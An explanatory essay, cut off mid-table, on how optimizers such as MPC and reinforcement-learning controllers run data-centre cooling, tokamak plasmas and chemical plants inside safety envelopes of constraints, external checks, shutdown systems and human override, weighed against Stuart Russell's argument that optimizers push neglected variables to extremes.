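# Control optimizers inside hard safety envelopes: data-centre cooling, tokamak plasma and industrial plants

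## The question and the parts of a controlled plant

Engineers have used optimization software to run physical equipment since the 1970s. At regular intervals, the software reads sensors, searches for the action with the best predicted score, such as the lowest energy use or the most product, and sends that action to the machinery. The part that searches is the optimizer. Engineers build a safety envelope around it, which consists of everything that restricts or overrides the optimizer: limits inside its own calculation, separate systems that check its commands, equipment that shuts the plant down, and people who can take over. Optimizers inside such envelopes run refineries and chemical plants, cool data centres and, in recent experiments, control the plasma in fusion devices.

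Their records are in some tension with a well-known argument about AI risk, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) stated briefly in *Of myths and moonshine*. If a system optimizes over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values unless something constrains them. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable, like King Midas, who got what he asked for and not what he wanted.

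A cooling plant fits the premise surprisingly well. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller whose score for each five-minute step is the negative of the energy that the chilling equipment used. The score does not include the temperature inside the building, so switching everything off would maximize it. But when the controller alternated with the older control rules for three months at each of two real facilities, it used less energy than the rules did and kept the occupants about as comfortable. Refineries have used optimizers for far longer, with no well-known disaster of the Midas kind.

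Is Russell's argument wrong, or do these plants fall outside it? Much depends on the condition that nothing constrains the neglected variables, since the engineers in all these cases constrained a lot. The argument may also have a gap. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises the objection that Russell's claim is "not immediately obvious". The claim looks likely where a system maximizes or minimizes something and so reaches values that would not occur naturally, but less certain where a variable need only reach some plausible value. Even so, the essay's title counts keeping variation small, a modest-sounding goal, among the dangerous ones. Cutting an energy bill is a minimizing task, while holding a plasma in a chosen shape is closer to reaching a plausible value.

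### Three optimizers at work

Chillers, pumps and cooling towers carry heat away from the thousands of servers in Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment to human operators. By 2018 the software was applying the settings itself, as Gamble and Gao describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, neural networks take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that also meets a set of safety constraints. In the worst case, servers would overheat and services such as Gmail and YouTube would go down. The controller of Luo and colleagues was developed from this system. It ran the chillers of a university campus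 and of a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. A bad failure there would leave rooms hot and perhaps have more serious consequences for the clinic.

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel in which magnetic coils hold a hydrogen plasma, hotter than the core of the Sun, away from the walls. The plasma does not stay in place by itself. In the simulation of the spherical tokamak MAST-U used in *Praxist* (2026), an uncontrolled plasma column runs away vertically as fast as in experiments on the real machine. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that controlled all 19 control coils of TCV, a tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, setting their voltages 10,000 times a second. The network was scored on how closely the plasma's current, position and shape followed the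 experimenters' targets. The outcome to avoid, according to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022), is contact between the plasma and the wall, which cools the plasma and may cause damage. A TCV plasma lasts at most three seconds, and the machine then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset. Disruptions, which are sudden losses of confinement that put heat and mechanical loads on the machine, are more serious in larger tokamaks.

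Refineries and chemical plants are the oldest case. Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit model of the plant to plan a short sequence of adjustments, carries out the first one, then takes new measurements and plans again. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports that engineers at Shell first applied their version in 1973, and that industry had at least 4,500 MPC applications worldwide by the end of 1999. A typical MPC controller adjusts quantities such as flow rates every minute to move a processing unit towards its most profitable operating point and keep it there. At worst, a plant could release flammable or toxic material and then catch fire or explode, killing people on the site and possibly beyond it, which is far more serious than the worst outcome in data-centre cooling or a tokamak.

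Reinforcement learning (RL) produced both the cooling and the plasma controllers. In RL, the controller reads the state of the system at each step and takes an action, and the training program returns a number, the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the controller so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely, without anyone supplying the right action. The result is a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into actions.

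The trials can happen in a simulator or on the real equipment. Degrave and colleagues trained their network in simulation, usually for one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. They then loaded the trained network on to the tokamak without further tuning, and during the experiment it only calculated voltages from readings. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so their controller learned from the building's own data and kept learning while it ran the plant. About 5 percent of the time, it deliberately tried an action that looked promising but uncertain. MPC does not use this kind of trial and error. Engineers fit the model to data from plant tests, and the optimizer works from that model.

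### The control loop and the layers around it

An electric water heater shows the basic mechanism. The owner turns a dial to 60 °C. A sensor measures the tank's temperature, and a thermostat compares the reading with the dial. The thermostat turns the heating element on if the water is too cold and off once it is warm enough. This repeated cycle of measuring, comparing and acting is a control loop. The 60 °C is the setpoint, the target value that the loop is meant to hold.

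The owner could add an optimizer, a gadget that picks the setpoint hour by hour to cut the electricity bill. It moves the dial but doesn't control the heating element directly. With no other instructions, it would turn the dial right down, leaving a tank of tepid water in which Legionella bacteria can grow, so somebody has to give it a minimum temperature. Many heaters also have a separate cut-out that breaks the circuit if the water gets far too hot and keeps the power off until someone presses a reset button. The cut-out works whatever the optimizer does with the dial, but it doesn't stop the water from getting too cool.

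An industrial plant has the same parts, only more of them. From the bottom up:

1. The equipment: pumps, valves, chillers, magnetic coils and their power supplies.
2. Local controllers, each of which holds a setpoint such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. In the typical plant that Qin and Badgwell describe, these loops run every second.
3. The optimizer, which chooses the setpoints. A refinery may stack several: MPC every minute, an economic optimizer for each unit every hour, and another for the whole plant every day.
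4. External checks, which compare the optimizer's commands with a separate list of limits and can reject or change them.
5. The shutdown system. Process engineers call it a safety instrumented system: separate sensors, logic and valves or switches that bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed.
6. The human operator, who watches the alarms and can take control.

Some upper layers bypass the lower ones. A shutdown system, for example, acts directly on the equipment, as the heater's cut-out does. In *Control systems*, the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes ordinary process control, which keeps the plant within normal operating limits, from protection, which keeps it within the wider safe operating limits. Protection comes in two forms. A trip detects that the plant has gone past a set point and acts to bring it back to a safe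 state. An interlock blocks a dangerous command from a person or the control system before it takes effect. HSE wants both to be sufficiently independent of the control system that one fault does not disable the controller and its protection together.

The plasma controller departs from this pattern because it has no layer of local controllers beneath it to steady the plasma. Conventional tokamak control nests several controllers inside one another, but Degrave and colleagues replaced them with a single network that sends voltage commands to the coils' power supplies. Chemical plants, by contrast, have further layers of protection beyond the operator. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, lists these in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022): relief valves and flares, then dikes and catch tanks, and last the emergency services.

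### Internal constraints and external checks

Google's cooling system has the same sort of limit in two places. The data centre's operators write a list of safety constraints, and the AI vets its chosen actions against that list. The instructions then travel from the cloud to the data centre, where, as Gamble and Gao explain, the local control system verifies them against its own constraints. The operators' list is an internal constraint, a limit that engineers write into the optimizer's problem and that the optimizer must respect. The local verification is an external check, because a separate system enforces it. The system in Luo and colleagues also has both. Its optimizer discards candidate actions that break its constraints, and the building management system can still modify the remaining action before passing it to the equipment.

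An internal constraint is only as reliable as the calculation that contains it. The cooling optimizer can guarantee a limit on its own command, such as a maximum chiller setpoint, because it can check the command before sending it. It cannot guarantee that the water temperature will stay below 45 °F for the next 15 minutes, because that depends on a prediction. Luo and colleagues promise only that the limit holds if the prediction model is correct.

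In the plasma controllers, internal constraints are looser still. During training, Degrave and colleagues stopped the simulation whenever it crossed an operational limit, for instance on coil current, and gave the policy a large negative reward, so the network learned to stay away from those limits. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) also ends training runs when, among other things, the plasma's minor radius shrinks below 0.2 metres or its current strays more than 50 kiloamperes from the target. But networks trained this way do not check each command against the limits before sending it, so any guarantee has to come from outside the network. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) describes a controller whose coil voltage commands are clipped if they change by more than 20 volts per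 millisecond, however badly the network has learned.

This matters for deciding how much the optimizer and the envelope each helped to keep a plant within its limits. Suppose a plant runs for a year without crossing a temperature limit. If an external check rejected 400 commands, it deserves much of the credit. If it rejected none, either the optimizer chose well or the year was easy. An external check can log its rejections so that someone can count them. The effect of internal constraints is harder to measure, because the optimizer discards bad candidates as part of its normal operation and may do so thousands of times in a single step. Engineers wrote those limits, which puts them in the envelope, but whether they hold can depend on how accurate the optimizer's predictions are.

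### What counts as a safe record

People who report on these systems mean different things by safety. The strictest meaning would be that the plant never had to hand control to a backup. A weaker one is that no reading crossed a limit, a still weaker one is that no equipment was damaged, and the weakest is that nobody was hurt.

The process industries sort such events into tiers. In the CCPS version, Tier 1 covers the worst events, such as a death, an injury that keeps a worker off the job, a fire costing the company at least $100,000 or a large release of dangerous material. Tier 2 covers smaller events of the same sort. Tier 3 covers near misses, including excursions past a safe operating limit and demands, in which the plant reaches a state where a protection layer must act. A demand counts as a near miss even when the protection works, so a plant whose shutdown system stops a runaway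 reaction records a demand even if nobody is hurt. HSE notes that failures of an ordinary control system can raise the demand rate on the safety system. A plant with a poor optimizer and a good shutdown system could therefore have an excellent injury record for years.

Injury figures also mislead because slips and falls have little to do with whether a reactor is under control. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel reviewed the company's US refineries and warned that excellent personnel safety statistics are no indication of process safety. Keim repeated that warning when testifying for the American Petroleum Institute (API). Near-miss counts also need sorting before they can be used to judge an optimizer, since they can include events like the CCPS example of a snow plow grazing a gas line. Outsiders can rarely do this sorting or see the counts that would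 help most in dividing the credit, because API's *Recommended Practice 754*, which sets out the tiers for refineries and petrochemical plants, treats Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for public reporting and reserves Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use at each site.

The AI trials use their own standards of success. Gamble and Gao write that their system operates "safely and dependably", but give no count of crossed limits or returns to the backup rules. Luo and colleagues report that their controller satisfied its constraints, meaning that it did so most of the time and at a rate comparable to the old rules, which also crossed some of the limits. In the plasma experiments, success mostly means keeping the current and shape close to their targets.

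### Where the credit might go

The good records may be due to the optimizer, if it predicts the plant well and keeps to its internal constraints, so that the layers around it seldom have to intervene. They could also be due to the envelope. In that case, the optimizer sometimes sends bad commands, or would if engineers let it, and the checks, shutdown systems and operators catch them. A mediocre optimizer inside the same envelope would then have much the same record.

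It may also be that the task is forgiving. Engineers know most of what can go wrong in a chiller plant, trouble usually takes minutes to develop, and a set of tested rules can take over. Trouble in a plasma develops much faster, but on a small research machine, losing the plasma may mean little more than waiting for the next attempt. If the task is easy enough, even a poor optimizer with a weak safety envelope might do well.

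The explanations can all be partly true, in proportions that vary by plant, and some design choices fit more than one. For example, Gamble and Gao say they kept the cooling system within a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller energy savings. The narrower range is part of the envelope, but it also made the optimization easier.

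## Model predictive control and operation close to the limits

Google narrowed its cooling system's operating range, whereas refineries buy MPC to run a unit closer to a limit without crossing it more often, which can be worth a lot of money. The effect on safety depends on how strictly the calculation enforces limits, which is often less strictly than the word "limit" suggests.

### One cycle of the calculation

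A distillation column is a tall, heated vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. The lighter component leaves at the top as vapour and the heavier one leaves at the bottom as liquid. An MPC controller might adjust the flow of steam that heats the column while tracking the impurity in the product and the liquid level. Control engineers call the steam flow, which the optimizer commands, an input because it goes into the plant, and they call the impurity and the level outputs.

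Commercial MPC products differ in detail, but those that Qin and Badgwell surveyed run through roughly the same cycle:

1. Measure. The controller reads the inputs, the outputs and any disturbance that it can measure but not change, such as the temperature of the incoming feed.
2. Correct the model. If the model predicted an impurity of 4.4 percent for this moment and the analyser reads 4.6, most products simply add 0.2 to every later prediction.
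3. Predict. For any candidate sequence of steam adjustments, the model gives the impurity and the level at each step over a prediction horizon. Engineers generally make the horizon long enough to capture the full effect of the last adjustment.
4. Optimize. The controller searches for the sequence that has the lowest total cost and respects the limits.
5. Act and repeat. It sends only the first adjustment to the plant, throws away the rest of the plan and starts again with fresh readings.

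The later steps of the plan matter even though the controller discards them, because extra steam might take half an hour to change the impurity. A controller that looked only one minute ahead would predict almost no effect and might keep adding more steam.

With one input and one output, the cost is usually a sum of squares:

$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{P}\left[q\,(y_{k+j}-r_{k+j})^2+t\,s_j^2\right]+\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}\left[a\,(u_{k+j}-u^{*})^2+b\,(\Delta u_{k+j})^2\right]$$

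Here *k* is the present step and *j* counts steps into the future. The term with weight *q* penalizes any distance between the predicted output *y* and the path *r* that the engineers want it to follow, over a horizon of *P* steps. The term with *a* pulls the input *u* towards its target *u\**, and the term with *b* discourages abrupt changes in the input, Δ*u*, over the *M* steps that the controller plans. The remaining term, with *t*, belongs to the limits:

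$$u_{\min}\le u_{k+j}\le u_{\max}$$

$$\Delta u_{\min}\le \Delta u_{k+j}\le \Delta u_{\max}$$

$$y_{\min}-s_j\le y_{k+j}\le y_{\max}+s_j,\qquad s_j\ge 0$$

If the model is linear, this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. The largest controller in the survey, on an olefins plant, had 603 outputs and 283 inputs.

Choosing the weights is harder than solving the optimization problem. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of a controller with one input and one output whose response changed character only when the weight on input movement changed tenfold. Even without the most aggressive settings, the engineer had to pick a value between 10 and 1,000, largely by trial and error.

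### Why output limits are soft

The limits on *u* and Δ*u* are action constraints. Like the cooling optimizer's maximum setpoint, they apply to the command itself. The limit on *y* is an observation constraint. It applies to a future sensor reading, so it depends on the model's prediction. The slack variable *s* allows the predicted output to go past its limit, but adds a penalty for doing so.

Suppose a vessel has a temperature limit of 100 °C, a disturbance has pushed it to 103 °C, and full cooling lowers the temperature by 2 °C a minute. No plan can bring it below 100 °C within one minute, so if the limit is hard, the optimization problem has no solution and the optimizer returns no command. With slack, the optimizer can allow an excess of 1 °C after one minute and none after two, and it commands full cooling.

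Hard output limits can also make a plant unstable. In a boiler drum, for example, adding cold water collapses steam bubbles, so the level falls before it rises. A controller that must keep the level above a hard minimum at every step may cut the water when it should add some. Qin and Badgwell found that every product offered hard limits on inputs but only three offered them on outputs, and they advised care in using the output limits.

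When a limit is softened with a squared penalty, the optimizer exceeds it slightly whenever doing so improves the rest of the objective. Suppose that going past the limit by *s* lowers the other terms of the objective by *cs*, perhaps by avoiding a large valve movement. The optimizer then minimizes *ts*² − *cs*, and the minimum is at *s* = *c*/(2*t*). Increasing *t* shrinks this excess but never removes it, because a squared penalty is almost flat near the limit. With a penalty proportional to *s*, the best excess is exactly zero once the weight is larger than *c*. One nonlinear product in the survey used a penalty of this kind.

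Some output limits matter more than others, and a single set of weights expresses that badly. Several products therefore let engineers rank the limits, so that the controller gives up the least important ones first when it cannot meet them all. The controller may still give up ranked limits, so a limit that the plant must never cross needs protection outside the controller, such as an independent shutdown system.

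### The optimizer that sets the targets

In almost all the products, a second optimizer sets the target *u\** and the end point of the path *r* at each cycle. It calculates only the steady state where the plant should settle, given the latest disturbances, the limits and the economic targets from the hourly optimizer above it. The dynamic calculation then determines how to move the plant there.

In some products this steady-state problem is a linear program, with linear profit and limits. With two inputs, the permitted settings form a polygon. Profit rises steadily in one direction across it, so the best point is always at a corner, where two limits meet. Measurement noise can shift the edges slightly from one minute to the next, and the target may then jump between corners. To reduce these jumps, engineers filter the signals or penalize changes in the target. Other products use a quadratic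 objective, whose best point can lie inside the polygon.

Qin and Badgwell treat it as well known that a process unit's most economic operating point often lies where several limits intersect. Russell predicts that an optimizer will push unconstrained variables to extreme values. A refinery's optimizer also pushes variables to extremes, but engineers have decided where those extremes are. If they have put a limit in the wrong place, the optimizer will tend to take the plant to that limit.

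### Fifty years of use

Two groups developed MPC independently in the 1970s. Jacques Richalet and colleagues described their version at a conference in 1976, with applications to a power plant's steam generator, a PVC plant and the main column of a refinery's catalytic cracking unit. Using it on the column earned an extra $150,000 a year. Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker of Shell presented dynamic matrix control in 1979, six years after the company first used it. Its model predicted each output as a weighted sum of past input changes, and a least-squares calculation found the best input changes to make next.

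That calculation contained no limits. Shell's engineers soon added a correction that steered inputs away from their limits, and in 1983 they recast the problem as a quadratic program with explicit limits on inputs and outputs. Ranked limits, and ways to recover when no solution met every limit, came later in the decade. At Shell, at least, much of the work after the first optimizer went into its internal constraints.

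Qin and Badgwell's total of model predictive control applications for 1999 was more than twice their figure from five years earlier. Only 93 of the applications were nonlinear. Refining accounted for two-thirds of those that the vendors classified. The figures are rough because each vendor decided what counted as one application. One might cover a whole chemical plant, and another an engine controller with thousands of copies.

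More recently, Forbes and colleagues wrote that the process industries often consider MPC a required solution. In a survey by the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2019), about two-thirds of respondents said that MPC had had a high impact. Only about a quarter said the same of robust control, which designs for uncertainty in the model. *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) also describes MPC as widely used in the process industries, but nonlinear MPC as less common, so most working controllers still approximate a nonlinear plant with a linear model.

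### The profit comes from the margin

Richalet and colleagues pointed out early on that steadier control is profitable mainly because it lets a company move its target closer to a limit. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) gives the same reason for MPC's popularity in distillation and reaction processes.

Suppose a column makes a product that may contain at most 5.0 percent impurity, and the buyer tolerates a breach in 5 percent of samples. Purifying further uses more steam, so the company wants the highest average impurity that the buyer's tolerance allows. If the impurity follows a normal distribution, 5 percent of samples lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Under the old controls the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, so the highest acceptable mean is 5.0 − 1.645 × 0.5 = 4.18 percent. MPC cuts the standard deviation to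 0.2 percentage points, so the mean can rise to 5.0 − 1.645 × 0.2 = 4.67 percent, which saves steam while keeping the breach rate at 5 percent.

If the limit is wrong and trouble really starts at 4.7 percent, roughly 15 percent of samples under the old controls exceed that level, which is about one standard deviation above their mean. Under MPC, 44 percent of samples exceed it, because it is only 0.14 standard deviations above the mean.

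| | Old controls | MPC, higher target | MPC, old target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean impurity (%) | 4.18 | 4.67 | 4.18 |
| Samples above 5.0 | 5% | 5% | 0.002% |
| Samples above 4.7 | 15% | 44% | 0.5% |
| Samples above 5.5 | 0.4% | 0.002% | far below 0.001% |

The old controls let the process vary widely, so the company kept its average far from the limit. That distance also unintentionally protected it against mistakes about where the limit was. With better control, the company no longer needed the distance to allow for variation, and it moved the average closer to the limit to increase profit. A common quality index, C<sub>pk</sub>, would not show the change. It is the distance from the mean to the nearer limit divided by three standard deviations, and it equals 0.55 both before and after.

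Tight control makes samples above 5.5 percent about 200 times rarer, even with the higher target, so the plant is safer if only large excursions do harm. If harm begins sharply at the true limit, the plant is much less safe. If harm grows in proportion to the excess over 4.7 percent, the average harm rises by about 70 percent. A company could also keep its old target and use the whole improvement for safety, as the last column shows. Whoever sets the target and the limits makes this choice, so it is hard to credit or blame the optimizer for the result.

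### How MPC controllers go wrong

A biased sensor can put the effective limit in the wrong place even when the limit was entered correctly. If the analyser reads 0.3 points low, the controller holds the reading at an average of 4.67 while the true impurity averages 4.97, and by the same arithmetic as before, 44 percent of samples exceed the 5.0 limit. The correction in step 2 doesn't help, because it shifts the model to match the biased reading. According to Qin and Badgwell, most products could detect a sensor that failed completely, but generally not one that drifted or developed a bias within its normal range.

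Complete sensor failures are easier to handle. If engineers have marked a reading as critical, the two leading products switch themselves off when it disappears. For other readings, they substitute the model's prediction and carry on, which leaves that variable without feedback. Losing a sensor can also make the remaining control problem much harder. In a 1988 simulation of a catalytic cracking unit, an oxygen analyser failed and left the controller with two temperatures that responded almost identically to its adjustments. Controlling them separately would have required huge adjustments. A supervisory routine detected this and stopped controlling one of the temperatures. When the routine was turned off, the controller's adjustments became erratic.

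The model can also be wrong. Engineers typically fit it by running the plant around the clock for 5 to 15 days and stepping each input up or down 8 to 15 times, and it usually predicts poorly outside the range of that test. Forbes and colleagues add that the experiments that yield the best data are also the most likely to push the process past its operating limits. A cautious test may therefore yield little data near the limits, where the optimizer will tend to run the plant.

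Even a good model becomes less accurate as feedstocks change and equipment wears. In a survey of Japanese MPC users cited by Forbes and colleagues, 33 percent named responding to deteriorating performance as a major problem. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) proposes combining statistical monitoring with automatic adjustment of the controller. It notes that existing methods for adapting the model generally fail if the initial model is completely inaccurate. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) recommends tracking additional process measurements to find out whether the plant has changed.

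Finally, operators switch controllers off, sometimes when the controller is working correctly. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper machine on which two steam pressures control the paper's moisture at two points. After a disturbance, one steam pressure reaches its maximum. Two separate loops would bring the first moisture reading back to target and leave the second far off. MPC lets the first drift below its target to bring the second closer. This looks like an overreaction to an operator used to separate loops, and one who doesn't understand the controller may turn it off for the rest of the shift. Other operators leave everything to the controller, and neither group provides a good check on the optimizer.

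It is hard to tell from this evidence how often MPC has contributed to an accident. Qin and Badgwell's figures came from vendors and count installations, not operating hours or incidents, while Forbes and colleagues treat deterioration mainly as a loss of benefits. Accident investigators might also blame a drifting sensor without recording that an optimizer had moved the plant closer to its limit. The absence of a famous MPC disaster is some evidence of safety, but weaker than fifty years and thousands of installations would suggest.

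### Learned controllers on chemical plants

Chemical plants have used RL partly for jobs that MPC and simpler controllers could not do. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The column runs partly on waste heat, and rain or snow can quickly disturb it. Attempts to automate two of its valves had failed, so operators set them by hand. An RL controller took over the valves and ran continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022), the control-system manufacturer that ran the trial with the plant's owner, JSR, reports that all of the product met its specifications.

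Yokogawa had developed the algorithm, called FKDPP, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The controller learned in a simulator engineers had built from the plant's design data. They then compared its choices with live data and past operating records, including periods when something went wrong, while experienced operators judged its instructions. Operators typed the controller's proposed valve settings into the control system themselves during this stage, according to *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later Yokogawa account that includes interviews with plant staff. The companies let the controller act directly only after this stage.

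The plant kept its existing interlocks throughout, and its main control system kept running alongside emergency shutoff devices and fire and gas protection. The companies had also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. One member of staff said they had no worries because they could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. The operators seem to have been less relaxed. Several phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

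The controller returned to service after a maintenance shutdown. By March 2023 it had controlled the column for almost a year, and ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, adopted it permanently. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C, but this comparison doesn't show how RL would perform against a working MPC controller. Yokogawa's accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether the model changed. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The later account describes a new, more stable version that went into service after the 2022 shutdown.

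To judge how much credit the optimizer deserves, it would be most useful to know how often the interlocks acted and how often operators stepped in. Yokogawa says only that the trial needed basically no human intervention. That is encouraging, but the controller had just two valves, and the staff describe it as keeping the liquid level within 5 percent of its target. A narrow task could explain the result as well as a good optimizer could.

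ENEOS, the oil company whose group includes ENEOS Materials, has given AI a larger job at its Kawasaki refinery. Working with the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, it first ran a butadiene extraction unit autonomously for two days (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant*, 2021), then began continuous operation in January 2023 (ENEOS, 2023). In January 2024 the partners moved on to a crude oil distillation unit, where the system tracks 24 key variables and adjusts 13 valves at once, including during switches from one crude oil to another. ENEOS (2024) reports better stability and efficiency than under manual operation. It does not state whether the system uses RL or which protections surround it, so the case offers little evidence about what keeps AI control safe, though it does show how far such control has spread.

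The checks around such controllers are easier to see in car factories. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes learned controllers that have worked on ten production lines since 2023, with no safety incidents attributed to them. Software retrains the models about three times a quarter for each product, mostly because equipment or processes have changed, and tests each new model on past data. About 22 percent fail. A conventional controller takes over while the plant is between models. The software also penalizes controllers that change setpoints a lot, because operators distrust them. When engineers removed this penalty at one factory for six months, operators overrode 23 percent of the controllers, even though all of them had met the targets for accuracy and C<sub>pk</sub>. The overrides may have been needless, but meeting those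 targets does not prove it, because C<sub>pk</sub> cannot distinguish a plant with a wide margin from one running close to a misplaced limit.

Learned control is becoming an ordinary product feature. On 19 November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). A machine-written news summary, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), reports that the new function uses FKDPP and runs in the same field controller as the plant's ordinary loops. If so, a fault in that controller could disable both the AI and the loops that would otherwise replace it, and the plant would need protection that runs on separate hardware.

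## How learned controllers run cooling plants

Yokogawa and ENEOS have published little about how their controllers choose an action. Cooling engineers have disclosed more, and Luo and colleagues printed their controller's complete decision rule. It shows where the learned part of the controller ends and the rules written by people begin.

A chiller is a large refrigerator. It takes heat out of the chilled water that cools the building and passes it to a second loop, the condenser water, which carries it to cooling towers outside. Running the towers harder makes the condenser water colder, so the chiller uses less power but the tower fans use more. The best balance shifts with the weather and the load. Conventional plants use coarse rules for such trade-offs, so an optimizer has room to improve on them.

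### From recommendations to direct control

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first version of Google's system. Engineers trained several neural networks, together called an ensemble, on past readings from thousands of sensors. Each network predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two further ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the system's recommendations would not take the data centre past its operating limits. Human operators vetted each recommendation before carrying it out.

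In a live data centre, the system cut cooling energy by up to 40 percent and the PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, by 15 percent. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, a 15 percent cut in the overhead would bring PUE to about 1.10 and lower total electricity use by 1.6 percent. The published evidence is a graph of one typical test day. PUE fell when operators turned the recommendations on and jumped back up when they turned them off. This is good evidence that the recommendations worked that day, but it shows very little about how they would work in unusual conditions.

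The operators themselves prompted the move to direct control. They told DeepMind that they had learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more machines, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The 2018 version therefore dropped the step in which a person looked at every action. In its place, Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, which fall roughly into this order over the life of a command:

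1. Uncertainty estimation. The software calculates its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and eliminates those with low confidence.
2. Two-layer verification, by the AI and then by the local control system.
3. Constant communication between the cloud software and the plant.
4. Continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints.
5. Automatic failover to a neutral state if the AI violates them.
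6. Smooth transfer during a failover, so that the equipment does not change abruptly.
7. Conventional rules and heuristics, which take over whenever the AI is not in control.
8. Human override, which is always available and takes priority over the AI.

Only uncertainty estimation and the first half of the verification take place inside the optimizer. Most of the list deals with what happens after the optimizer has sent a bad command or stopped sending commands. The failover also reacts after a violation has happened. This is tolerable in a cooling plant, where a temperature slightly over its limit usually leaves time to recover, but it would be a poor arrangement for equipment that fails in milliseconds.

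Gamble and Gao planned to widen the narrowed operating range as the technology matured. Even within that range, the reported improvement in kilowatts per ton of cooling grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. A ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat. Gamble and Gao credit the gain to extra training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over roughly the same period.

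The comparison can't show whether they are right, because the baseline was the plant's performance before AI control, and changes in weather or equipment since then could account for part of the difference. Weather clearly mattered. One operator was impressed that the AI used winter conditions to produce colder water than normal. The drop from 40 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in 2018 also doesn't show that direct control did worse, because the two figures measure different things and the later system worked in a narrower range.

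### How BCOOLER chooses a command

BCOOLER, the controller that Luo and colleagues built, is the closest relative of Google's with a published algorithm, and its task was harder in some ways. It coordinated several chillers, chose how many pumps to run and faced a load that changed with the number of people in the building, whereas the load in a Google data centre is fairly stable. It acted every five minutes and had to reach each decision within one minute:

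1. Generate candidates. An action has 12 parts, such as the temperature setpoint of each chiller and the flow of condenser water. Even a coarse grid gives about 10 million combinations. The program builds them up one part at a time and drops those that break an action constraint as it goes, which leaves about 100,000. Most are close to the current settings and a few are further away.
2. Predict. Ten neural networks each take 50 sensor readings and one candidate action. They predict average energy use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained readings will reach in that time.
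3. Filter. The program removes every candidate whose pessimistic prediction breaks an observation constraint.
4. Select. It usually picks the candidate with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use, and about 5 percent of the time it explores.

For a candidate *a*, let *μ* be the mean of the ten predictions and *σ* their standard deviation. The subscript *c* marks a constrained reading with upper limit *u<sub>c</sub>*, and *E* marks energy. The filter keeps the set

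$$A_{\text{safe}}=\{a:\ \mu_c(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\le u_c\ \text{ for every } c\}$$

For a lower limit, the margin works in the other direction. In normal operation the controller then chooses

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}}\left[\mu_E(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_E(a)\right]$$

and when it explores, it draws an action at random with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta\,[-\mu_E(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_E(a)]}}{\sum_{a'\in A_{\text{safe}}}e^{\beta\,[-\mu_E(a')+\alpha\,\sigma_E(a')]}}$$

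Luo and colleagues set *α* to 1 and *β* to 0.01. The filter always penalises actions on which the networks disagree. Normal selection also penalises them, but exploration favours them because trying an uncertain action produces informative data.

Suppose the water temperature has an upper limit of 45 °F and three candidates remain, with invented numbers:

| Candidate | Temperature (°F) | Pessimistic temperature | Energy (kW) | Cautious energy | Optimistic energy |
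|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.3 | 44.5 | 400 ± 10 | 410 | 390 |
| B | 44.0 ± 0.6 | 44.6 | 395 ± 30 | 425 | 365 |
| C | 44.7 ± 0.5 | 45.2 | 380 ± 10 | 390 | 370 |

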